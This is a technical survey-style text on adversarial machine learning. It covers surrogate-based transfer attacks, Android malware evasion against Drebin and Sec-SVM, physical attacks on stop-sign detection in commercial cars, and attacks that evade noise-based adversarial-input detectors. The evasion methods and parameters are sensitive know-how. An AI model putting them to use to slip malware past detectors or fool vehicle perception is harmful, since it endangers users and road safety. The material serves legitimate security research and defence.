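Suppose there are two features and the target's loss has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5. With a budget of 1, an attacker who knows the target raises its loss by 5. A surrogate with the gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with the target, so an attack built on it raises the target's loss by 4.8. A surrogate with the gradient (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 with the target, so an attack built on it doesn't change the target's loss. The attack still looks just as successful to the attacker, because it raises the surrogate's loss by 5.

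### Three measures of transfer

The size of the target's input gradient, ‖∇L‖, indicates how vulnerable the target is, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues compare it only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Such comparisons need caution, partly because the models' scores, like logits, have no common scale, so a larger gradient does not by itself make a target easier to evade.

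The alignment of the gradients, cos θ, is the ratio of what the attacker achieves with a surrogate to what the same budget would achieve with full knowledge of the target. It doesn't depend on the scale of either model's scores, so it can rank surrogates for one target. But the attacker can't compute it, because it requires the target's gradient.

Szegedy and colleagues had found that random noise is a poor attack, and alignment also helps explain why. A digit image has 784 pixels, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given gradient. To first order, random noise therefore changes the loss about 4% as much as an optimal change of the same length.

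The last measure is the variability of the surrogate's loss. The attacker's surrogate depends on which training examples the attacker happened to collect. Demontis and colleagues measure how much this matters with the variance of the loss over different training sets D from the same source:

V = E_D[L̂(x)²] − (E_D[L̂(x)])²

If the loss on an altered malware sample is 1 for every surrogate, each gives it a score of −1, the variance is 0, and every surrogate accepts the sample. If the loss is 3 for half of the surrogates and −1 for the other half, the average is also 1, but the variance is 4 and half of the surrogates detect the sample. An attacker who had trained only one surrogate, and happened to get one with a loss of 3, would see a large margin and couldn't tell that it came from a quirk of the training data.

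### Why the attack goes past the surrogate's boundary

Demontis and colleagues chose maximum-confidence attacks because, they write, it was already widely accepted that these transfer better than minimum-distance attacks. They cite Carlini and Wagner's test with κ, among other work. They illustrate the difference with a diagram but do not compare the two attacks experimentally.

The formula does provide an argument, at least for linear models. In the example with gradients (3, 4) for the target and (4, 3) for the surrogate, suppose the original input scores 6 on the target and 5 on the surrogate. Moving the input one unit in the surrogate's direction lowers the surrogate's score by 5 and the target's by 4.8.

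| Distance moved | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | −3.6 |

A minimum-norm attack on the surrogate stops at a distance of 1, where the target still detects the input. The attacker needs a margin of 1.25 on the surrogate to reach the target's boundary. An attacker who uses a budget of 2 gets well past both boundaries.

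An attacker who follows a linear surrogate must move 1/cos θ times as far as one who knows the linear target, which is 4% further at a cosine of 0.96 and twice as far at 0.5. As long as the cosine is positive, every additional step lowers the target's score, so an attacker whose utility doesn't penalize distance should move as far as the budget allows. If the cosine were negative, additional steps would make the input easier to detect.

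This also bears on the κ test, which could not separate the effect of the margin from that of the size of the change because the two rose together. On a linear surrogate they always rise together under the optimal attack, which gets a larger margin by moving the input further along the same line. The surrogate's confidence has no separate effect on the target, where the result depends on how far the input moves and how well the direction suits that model.

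### Results on Drebin and on digits

The experiments on Drebin used 1,000 malware samples, and the attacker could add up to 30 features to each but could not remove any. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features, trained on 30,000 apps, and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps. They tested SVMs with linear and RBF kernels, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, neural networks and random forests.

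They trained each type twice, once with strong and once with weak regularisation. Regularisation is a training penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, so a strongly regularised model is simpler and its score changes more smoothly.

Simpler targets were less vulnerable than more complex targets of the same type to an attacker who knew the model, which fits their smaller input gradients. Attacks also transferred better when they were built on simpler surrogates than on more complex ones of the same type. The simpler surrogates' loss varied less between training sets, and their gradients were on average better aligned with those of the targets.

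Demontis and colleagues tested these comparisons by counting which model did better in each of ten repetitions. For transfer with 30 added features, their p-values imply that the simpler surrogate did better in all ten repetitions for ridge classifiers and both kinds of SVM, and in nine for logistic regression and neural networks. These counts show a consistent direction but don't measure the size of the advantage. Repetitions that draw on one dataset are not fully independent, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low.

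The same pattern appeared on images of the digits 8 and 9. The attacker trained surrogates on 5,900 images, none of which had been used to train the target. Attacks built on the simpler surrogates worked about as well with a fifth of those images as with all of them. Better alignment was also associated with a higher error rate on the target, relative to the error rate from an attack built with knowledge of the target.

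The digit images show why the smallest change needed to fool a surrogate is a poor guide to choosing one. An attacker had to change an image more to fool a simple model than a complex one of the same type. A complex model's loss has many small peaks and dips, so the search soon finds a nearby image that the model gets wrong. Choosing the surrogate by distance would therefore favor the complex model, but the target may classify that image correctly, and the attack would then fail.

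Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were much more robust on Drebin than on digits. On digits, attacks built on most other models evaded them with small changes. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A Euclidean budget lets the attacker alter nearly every pixel slightly, which is enough to cross such a threshold in most trees. The Drebin attacker could add only a few whole features, and most trees never tested them.

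The comparison holds only for attacks on lists of features. Demontis and colleagues let the attacker add features but not remove them, so that the malware would keep its harmful functions. They assumed that an app with the resulting features could exist.

### From a list of features to a real app

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, dropped that assumption. They distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier works on, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A function φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). For an app, φ is Drebin's static analysis.

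It is hard to turn altered features back into an app because Drebin's analysis has no gradient and no inverse. An attack on the feature space may produce a feature list that corresponds to many different apps or to none. Image classifiers also compute features from pixels, but that computation is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels.

Pierazzi and colleagues therefore write the attack as a search over sequences of changes T to the app itself. For two classes, with a score that is positive for malware, it is

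minimise g(φ(T(z))) subject to four constraints on T

- The attacker must be able to carry out the changes automatically. Their own attack only adds code.
- The altered app must behave as before. No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the definition relies on a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- The app must look plausible to a person who inspects it. This often needs human judgement.
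- The changes must survive ordinary processing that involves no machine learning, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

Attacks on image classifiers often use a distance limit in place of separate requirements for preserved meaning and plausibility, because a barely changed picture still shows the same thing and looks normal. This doesn't work for software, where changing one instruction can break a program, while adding a large block of code that never runs leaves its behaviour intact.

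Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an altered app can evade a detector and still work only if a feature-space attack exists. When the detector is known, the best possible attack on lists of features therefore gives an upper limit on the success of real apps under the same feature constraints. If the attacker can also make every permitted feature change in a real object, a successful feature-space attack guarantees a successful real one. An attacker who can set each pixel of an image separately comes close to meeting this condition, but the author of an app does not.

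### Side-effect features

When the attacker adds code to introduce one feature, the code may bring others along. A function call needs parameters, and the parameters may depend on further components. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additions side-effect features, written η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

δ is the change the attacker wanted. The side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can push the score in either direction.

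Side effects are another reason an input that only just crosses the boundary is fragile. Suppose the intended changes lower an app's score from 2.0 to −0.1, but the side effects raise it by 0.3. The finished app scores 0.2, so the detector flags it. If the attacker had aimed for −1.5, the same side effects would have left the score at −1.2.

Side effects influence the two kinds of attack differently. If the planned change already has the lowest score that the feature limits allow, a real app can at best match that score, so side effects can only reduce the margin or leave it the same. If the planned change lies near the boundary, side effects may move the app further past it or back across it, and the attacker generally can't calculate which in advance.

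An attacker who knows the detector can largely avoid the problem by measuring the result. Pierazzi and colleagues first estimated all the features that each candidate piece of code would add, then chose pieces by their total effect on the score and checked the score again on the finished app. An attacker without access to the detector could still see which features had appeared, but not how the detector weights them.

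### Low and high confidence on working apps

Pierazzi and colleagues ran the attack with two goals. The low-confidence attack stops as soon as the score falls below zero. The high-confidence attack continues until the score is within the middle half of legitimate apps' scores. They argue against going further because unnecessary changes make an app more suspicious and more likely to break during modification. The high-confidence goal is thus a required margin, as with κ, but the scores of legitimate apps determine its size.

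They attacked plain Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version introduced in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). Sec-SVM caps the weight of every feature, so no small group of features can determine the label. If an app's score has to fall by 3 and no feature can lower it by more than 0.2, the attacker must add at least 15 features. With a plain SVM that has a few very large weights, the attacker might need only two or three.

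The dataset held about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. The researchers altered only malware that the classifier already detected.

| Classifier | Goal | Detected malware | Apps altered without a tool error | Evasion among those apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | Low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| Plain SVM | High confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
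| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the modification software failed. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in a research prototype and see no theoretical obstacle. An attacker using that prototype would have the success rate in the fourth column.

Those failures also give a rough measure of how much an attacker loses by seeking extra margin. The high-confidence attack produced an app 4.5 percentage points less often on the plain SVM and about 7 points less often on Sec-SVM, presumably because it needed more changes. Against a known classifier, the attacker gains nothing in return, since the low-confidence version already passes. Against an uncertain one, the extra margin could easily make up for the lost apps. If the high-confidence app were certain to pass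 the deployed detector, the low-confidence attack would do equally well only if its apps passed about 95% of the time for the plain SVM, or about 91% for Sec-SVM. The loss is even smaller for an attacker who falls back on the low-confidence version whenever the high-confidence one fails to build.

Pierazzi and colleagues did not measure whether the margin helps in this way. Their attacker knows the classifier completely, and both attacks reached 100% success against it. Owners of deployed detectors retrain them on new malware, which shifts the weights. Submitting both sets of apps to a retrained or different detector would have shown how many from each set still passed.

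The evidence that the altered apps still work is also indirect. The researchers installed and started each one on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, which shows that the app isn't badly damaged. The malicious functions should survive because, by design, the added code never runs. An earlier attack by Yang and colleagues, which also altered existing code, broke most of the apps it changed, on average after ten or more modifications.

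### What a count of features misses

Sec-SVM did make the attacker add more features, over 50 on average. Robustness is usually measured by the number of changed features, and by that measure the defence succeeded. Such an attack would have exceeded the limit of 30 in the experiment of Demontis and colleagues.

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that this measure overestimates the defence, because one piece of added code can bring in many features at once. Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes. The apps built to evade Sec-SVM had general statistics similar to those of the apps built to evade the plain SVM, and most stayed within the range of legitimate apps. If the manipulation cost is time or the risk of looking odd, Sec-SVM raised it only slightly.

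Tool errors are an exception. They were more common on Sec-SVM, by 9 points for the low-confidence attack and 12 for the high-confidence one, so the hardening did hinder the attacks somewhat, though a better tool might remove this difficulty.

The hardening also reduced detection of unmodified malware. Of the 5,952 malware samples in the test set, the plain SVM detected 90% before any attack and Sec-SVM only 69%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the defence and part to their version of the training procedure, which converged less well. An evasion rate calculated only on detected malware leaves out this difference, even though almost a third of the samples would have evaded Sec-SVM unaltered.

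Another defence restricts g. In a monotonic classifier, adding a feature cannot lower the score, so an attacker who can only add code to malware gains nothing by doing so. Pierazzi and colleagues report that such classifiers had high false positive rates in Windows malware detection and detected 13% less malware on average. The protection also depends on how the constraint is set. They point out that an attacker might instead start from a legitimate app and add a small amount of malicious code, but leave open whether that would succeed.

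### Real apps and unseen detectors together

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) still sorts attacks on Android detectors by whether they change apps or only lists of features. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, extended the original study of real apps, using about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018. They again found it practical to evade both Drebin and its hardened version. They also examined adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on altered malware with the correct label. Several of these researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

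*REPLICANT* (2026) combines the two demands that the Drebin studies treated separately. Its attacker changes real apps and begins with a surrogate, but can also submit apps to the target detector. The attacker trains a policy on the surrogate using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. For each app, the policy then decides what to change next and when to submit the app to the target, so the attacker doesn't solve a new optimisation problem each time.

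An attacker who can resubmit a rejected app and loses little from each rejection has less reason to build up margin in advance than one who has a single attempt. Suppose getting an app through adds 20 to the attacker's utility and another round of changes subtracts 1. The current version has a 60% chance of passing, and another round would make it certain to pass. If a rejection subtracts 2, submitting now and making the extra changes only after a rejection has an expected utility of 0.6 · 20 + 0.4 · (20 − 2 − 1) = 18.8, while making them first has a utility of 19. If a rejection subtracts only 1, submitting now has an expected utility of 19.2 and becomes the better choice.

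## Physical objects: success averaged over viewing conditions

Someone who alters a road sign controls only what the sign looks like, whereas the author of an Android app controls exactly which file the detector receives. The classifier receives a camera image of the sign, which also depends on the distance, the angle, the light and the camera's own noise. The attacker can't choose any of these images, and therefore needs the classifier to give the wrong label to many images of the same object.

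### Printing an altered image and photographing it

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested how well ordinary evasion attacks work when the classifier is given photographs of the altered pictures. They altered pictures so that Inception v3, an image classifier, would misclassify them. They then printed these on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and gave the cropped photos to the classifier.

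All three attacks in the comparison had the same budget, a change of at most ε to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

- The fast attack computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by ε, up or down, whichever makes the true class less likely.
- The basic iterative attack takes many steps of size 1, computing a new gradient before each.
- The least-likely-class attack takes the same small steps, but towards the class that the network considered least likely for the original picture.

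To measure what the camera undoes, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. Let S be the set of pictures that the network labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and let T be a transformation, here printing, photographing and cropping. Then

destruction rate = (pictures in S whose altered version gets the right label again after T) / (pictures in S)

If an attack succeeds on 80 pictures and 20 of them are classified correctly once photographed, the rate is 25%. The table gives the rates for randomly chosen pictures.

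| Largest change ε | Fast | Basic iterative | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. With ε at 16, the network's accuracy on the digital files was 36% under the fast attack, 28% under the basic iterative attack and 1% under the least-likely-class attack. On the photos, it was 36%, 49% and 60%, respectively.

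Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer patterns that the iterative attacks produce. Each small step corrects the previous ones, so the final change depends on exact pixel values. Photographing a picture blends neighbouring pixels. If an attack raises one pixel by 10 and lowers the next by 10, blending cancels the change, whereas it would preserve a change that raised both. The size of the change may also matter, since the iterative attacks don't always use the whole budget. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, changes in brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative ones.

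High confidence in the wrong label did not reliably help a picture survive being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the photo test with pictures that the network had mislabelled with a probability of at least 0.8. The destruction rate was lower than before at every ε for the fast attack, but higher at every ε for both iterative attacks. For the basic iterative attack at ε = 16, it rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. Each experiment used only 102 pictures, but the rate rose in all eight comparisons for the iterative attacks. They suspect that these attacks reach high confidence through adjustments that a camera destroys.

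The argument for extra margin in PDF malware attacks is weaker for physical objects. With PDF malware, only the classifier's threshold was uncertain. Photographing an object changes the score itself, so a large margin on the digital image may disappear in the photo.

### Stop signs from a moving car

A camera's view of a sign changes as a car approaches, whereas a phone held straight above a page gets nearly the same view each time. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this variation protects self-driving cars from such attacks. They altered photos of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. They made some of the images to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene, and others to fool a separate traffic-sign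 classifier, then tested all of them on YOLO.

| Attack | Built against | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Detector | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | Detector | 32% | 86% |
| Smallest change with a penalty | Detector | 51% | 93% |
| Fast | Sign classifier | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative | Sign classifier | 60% | 67% |
| Smallest change with a penalty | Sign classifier | 90% | 100% |

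The fast attack built against the sign classifier worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its coarser pattern, which is easier to see at a distance. The published percentages are consistent with counting only the signs that YOLO also found when unaltered at the same distance. At 1.5 metres, that would be 28 of the 100 signs for the detector and 9 of the 30 for the classifier, so the 22% would be two signs out of nine.

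Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it while YOLO processed two frames a second. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They concluded that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

The attacks in these tests were optimised for the label of one digital image, so the tests show only that an attack designed for one view tends to fail in others. Lu and colleagues also concede that their attack on YOLO needlessly targeted parts of its output unrelated to the stop sign. They left open whether anyone could build an object that fools a classifier under most viewing conditions.

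### Expectation over transformation

About a week later, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs*. He agreed that standard attacks are fragile and gave the example of a cat picture that a network labelled "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". He then optimised the picture over many random rescalings at once, and the result fooled the network at every scale he targeted.

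Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this into a general method called expectation over transformation. Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of light, so that the classifier receives t(x′) when the attacker makes x′. The attacker solves

maximise E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ · E[‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖]

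where E is the average over the distribution of transformations. The first term is the average log-probability of the class the attacker wants. The second penalises visible change. LAB is a way of coding colours so that the distance between two codes roughly matches the difference a person sees. The formula compares the altered and original objects after the transformation, because an observer sees the object in some pose and not the flat texture wrapped around it.

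Nobody can compute the average over infinitely many views exactly, so the attack estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a set of random views.
2. Compute the target's log-probability and the colour distance in each.
3. Trace both back through the transformation to find how each point of the image or texture affects them, and average these gradients over the views.
4. Change the image or texture a little in the direction of the average, keep its colours within the valid range, and start again with new views.

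A pattern that works only at one exact scale gains little because the views keep changing. Step 3 needs a transformation with a gradient. For a solid object with fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of a rendering is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so Athalye and colleagues used t(x) = Mx + b. They averaged over 40 views at a time and reused up to 80% of them in the next step to save computation.

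The network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average for 1,000 flat pictures, each tested under 1,000 random transformations. The average was 83.4% for 200 simulated solid objects, though the rate was much lower for some objects. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photos of each from many angles.

| Object | Target label | Target | Another wrong label | Right label |
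|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

An attacker who accepts any wrong label would have succeeded in 98% of the turtle photos and 90% of the baseball photos. The network had recognised the unaltered prints in every photo.

Athalye and colleagues found that the attacker generally has to alter the object more to cover a wider range of views. The attacker also has to guess the range, since no simulation reproduces every camera and printer. For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues added random lighting, camera noise and printing errors to the simulated views. The guess may not need to be exact. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that allows only for random noise, yet its images also survived other transformations better than those of standard attacks. A later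 test used the effect of noise on altered images to detect them.

The turtle was tested on a classifier, which did not settle the dispute about road signs, where a detector must first find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) still defended the sceptical view that October. But in Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, researchers who had put stickers on a real stop sign report that YOLO missed it in almost all frames of a video, despite changes in distance and angle. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had themselves built physical objects that fooled detectors, though they needed large changes, as they report in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

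### Confidence and success over five views

Athalye and colleagues report the share of views in which the classifier gives the target label. This share has no useful gradient, so their attack maximises the average log-probability of that label as a surrogate. An attacker can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose an attacker can make four versions of an object and tests each in five equally likely views. The classifier chooses between two classes, and a positive margin means it gives the wrong label the attacker wants.

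| Version | Margins in the five views | Average margin | Average log-probability | Successful views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.44 | −0.65 | 1 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.51 | 5 |
| C | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, −8.0 | 0.00 | −1.70 | 4 |
| D | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |

Expected confidence and expected success are different utilities. An attacker who maximises the average margin prefers A to B, although A succeeds in one view and B in all five, because A's large margin in that one view outweighs its narrow failures in the other four.

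The log-probability avoids this mistake and ranks B above A. It can't rise above zero, so raising a margin from 0.4 to 3.0 adds less than half a unit. But it has no lower limit, so one very bad view in C outweighs four good ones. As a result, the log-probability ranks D, which never succeeds, above C, which succeeds in four views out of five.

B crosses the boundary only slightly in each of the five views, which is enough if those views represent the real viewing conditions. If the real camera lowered every margin by 0.5, B would fail in all five views, while A would still succeed in one.

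In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) replace the average with a worst case. Their attacker divides the transformations into kinds, such as rotations and changes of light, and improves the result for the kind on which the attack does worst. Focusing on only one kind at a time makes the search unstable, so they use weights that favour the difficult kinds without ignoring the others. If each view in the example counts as a kind, this attacker chooses B, whose lowest margin is 0.4. Whether the worst view should count this much depends on how the victim uses the images.

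### From a missed frame to a missed sign

A car reacts to a sequence of frames. The five views could be frames recorded on the way to a stop sign, with an attacker who wants the detector to miss the sign. B and C would then both succeed against a car that takes a majority vote over the frames, but only B would fool a car that stores any sign it has recognised once.

Researchers have found large gaps between an attack's success against a detector and its effect on the whole driving system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tests three attacks on four detectors together with the rest of a driving system, which tracks objects from frame to frame, plans a route and controls the car. It identifies limitations that kept earlier attacks from affecting how the car drives, and proposes an attack designed for the whole system. *Experimental Evaluation of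 Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70% of the time had no effect on the full system.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector on four recent car models from popular brands. They built the attacks against two surrogate models and drove past altered stop and speed-limit signs at 5 miles an hour. They tested 30 combinations of these conditions, three times each. Two combinations hid the sign every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

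To find a cause, Wang and colleagues then showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment. These systems store a sign and its location until the car passes that spot, so a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach.

To estimate the effect, they divide the approach into m moments, each just long enough for the system to memorise a sign. If d is the distance at which the system normally starts to detect the sign, v the speed and t the time it takes to memorise it, then m = d/(vt). With fⱼ as the attack's success rate per frame in moment j,

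chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

A false sign needs to fool the system only once, because the car stores any sign it detects, whereas hiding a real sign requires fooling the system every time. If the car looks five times and the attack has an independent 50% chance of success each time, the attacker has a 97% chance of inventing a sign and a 3% chance of hiding one.

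One of the hiding attacks fooled a detector known to the attacker in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres away. Its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory was 6.6%. The choice of measure also changed which of two attacks from another paper looked better, a hiding attack or an appearing attack. The hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame, but its estimated success at the level of the car was 45.1%, against 87.6% for the appearing attack.

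The product treats the moments as independent, which probably makes hiding look harder than it is. The sign and the lighting stay the same throughout one approach, so failures to detect the sign are likely to occur on the same drives. Suppose an attack works at every moment on half of all drives and at no moment on the other half. It hides the sign on 50% of drives, but the product over five moments is 3%.

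Memory also can't fully explain why attacks failed in the car tests, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. Some of the attacks may not have transferred from the surrogate models. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and they could not inspect the commercial systems.

Two papers from August 2026 still report results for individual images, although the effect on a car would depend on how it stores and updates its readings of a sign. In an outdoor test, *AdROD* (2026) used a patch on a stop sign that had no effect on an ordinary YOLO detector until frame 126 of the approach. A car that had already recognised and stored the sign by then would not be fooled. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that four ordinary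 classifiers misread a speed-limit sign with two printed bars stuck to it, photographed at four distances, in 10 of 16 cases. Wang and colleagues point out that the result of this kind of attack, which turns one sign into another, depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the attacker needs the last reading of the speed-limit sign to be wrong. Otherwise, the first reading must be wrong.

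### False signs

If a car remembers the signs it detects, making it detect a false sign should be easier than hiding a real one, and newer tests on commercial cars support this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes pictures, designed with an image generator, that a detector classifies as traffic signs but a person takes for a logo or street art. Ma and colleagues drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. At night, a false stop sign fooled a detector in 47.8% of frames, but Ma and colleagues calculate that a car with memory would still register it every time.

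Ma and colleagues' attacker also needs people not to recognise the picture as a sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought it showed a real sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. An attacker who maximised only the classifier's confidence could end up with something close to an ordinary stop sign. When Ma and colleagues dropped the loss term that discourages this, the results often contained the word "STOP".

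A plain average over frames counts a success at 30 metres the same as one at 5, but the one at 30 metres is more useful to an attacker who wants a sudden stop, because recognition at close range may come too late to matter. In a driving simulator, the new attack by Ma and colleagues made the car stop for a false sign in all ten runs, while three rival attacks never did. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to range. In a comparison on real video, the detector recognised their picture from as far as 30 metres but one rival's only from about 15 metres, which left too little time to influence the car's decision.

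## Detectors of altered inputs: deceiving the classifier without being noticed

The attacks on road signs succeeded whenever the car's camera system gave the wrong reading. Some defenders of image classifiers add a second model, a detector, which checks each image for signs of tampering and raises an alarm if it finds them. The attacker then needs a wrong label and no alarm on the same image. Let D(x) be the detector's score, with an alarm if it is positive, and let t be the label the attacker wants:

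find x′ such that the label is t, D(x′) < 0 and d(x, x′) ≤ B

The utility is 1 if x′ meets all three conditions and 0 otherwise. Separate success rates for each condition don't determine how often an attack meets all three. If an attack gets the wrong label on 90% of images and avoids the alarm on 50%, it does both on between 40% and 50% of images.

### What noise does to the logits

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) describes a detector based on the conjecture that common attacks find changes that work only for one exact image. The detector adds random noise to the image many times and records the logits each time. If the image is an unaltered photo of a dog, the logits hardly change, although the "dog" logit may lose a little of its lead over the others. If an attacker has altered a photo of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", the noise partly undoes the effect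 of the alteration, and the "cat" logit rises relative to the "dog" logit.

Let y be the label the network gives and z any other class. The shift towards z caused by noise η is

g(x, η) = [Z_z(x + η) − Z_y(x + η)] − [Z_z(x) − Z_y(x)]

The detector averages this over many samples of noise. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector also subtracts the mean shift for clean images and divides by the standard deviation of their shifts. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold for any class z. The threshold limits the false alarm rate, the share of clean images that the detector flags.

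Roth and colleagues tested this mainly on maximum-confidence attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. On their best CIFAR-10 network, the detector flagged 99.1% of altered images and 0.2% of clean ones. On five networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it flagged at least 99.6% of altered images, with false alarm rates below 2%. They also tested an attacker who knew about the test and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, much as the makers of the 3D-printed turtle had averaged over views. The detector flagged 71.4% of these images on the same CIFAR-10 network, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%.

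Roth and colleagues found that an altered image typically lies in a narrow cone surrounded by the region of its original class, so most random steps favour that class. Closeness to the decision boundary did not explain this effect in their images, because the altered ones were farther from the nearest boundary on average (0.37) than the clean ones (0.27). This distance is measured in the most vulnerable direction, which random noise rarely follows.

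Nearness to the boundary is a weakness of minimum-norm attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) blurred images that their attack had moved only just past the boundary, and the classifier then labelled 80% of them correctly.

### Too little confidence and too much

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) rearranges the noise statistic so that, before standardisation, it equals the label's lead over class z on the image without added noise, minus its average lead with noise added. The statistic therefore measures how much of the lead is lost to noise. The leads below are invented.

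| Image labelled "dog" | Lead over "cat" | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Cat with the smallest change that works | 0.2 | −4 | 4.2 |
| Cat altered for the highest confidence | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Cat altered to resemble a clean dog | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A detector with a threshold of 3 flags the cat image that only just crossed the boundary, because noise restores its original label. It also flags the cat image classified as "dog" with the highest confidence. Under noise, that image is still classified as "dog" by a wide margin, but its abnormally large lead shrinks by 10. Averaging the attack over noise makes the label more stable without bringing the lead down to a normal size, which would explain why the informed attacker of Roth and colleagues did so poorly.

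The paper therefore changed the attacker's goal from maximising the lead to minimising ‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖² within the budget, where x_t is a clean image the attacker picks from the target class. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the noise test flagged only 17% of the images, or 10% when the test used ten kinds of noise. The loss contains no noise, so most of the improvement came from giving the altered images ordinary logits. Averaging the same loss over noise reduced detection to 0%.

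Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently published a very similar attack. Let h be the average logits of clean images with the label t, and h′ the average logits of the same images with noise. Their attacker minimises

α · ‖Z(x′) − h‖ + (1 − α) · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′‖

with α = 0.25. Both terms grow if the target's logit rises above its usual value, so the attacker loses utility by being too convincing. Hosseini and colleagues compared this with a Carlini-Wagner loss that demands a lead of κ = 50, on a CIFAR-10 network and with the same budget of 8/255. They also trained a small neural network to detect altered images from their logits with and without noise. The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 5%, as ranges over four strengths of noise.

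| Attacker's loss | Noise test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 50 | 55–99.9% | 99–100% |
| Lead of 50, averaged over noise | 49–88% | 82–99.6% |
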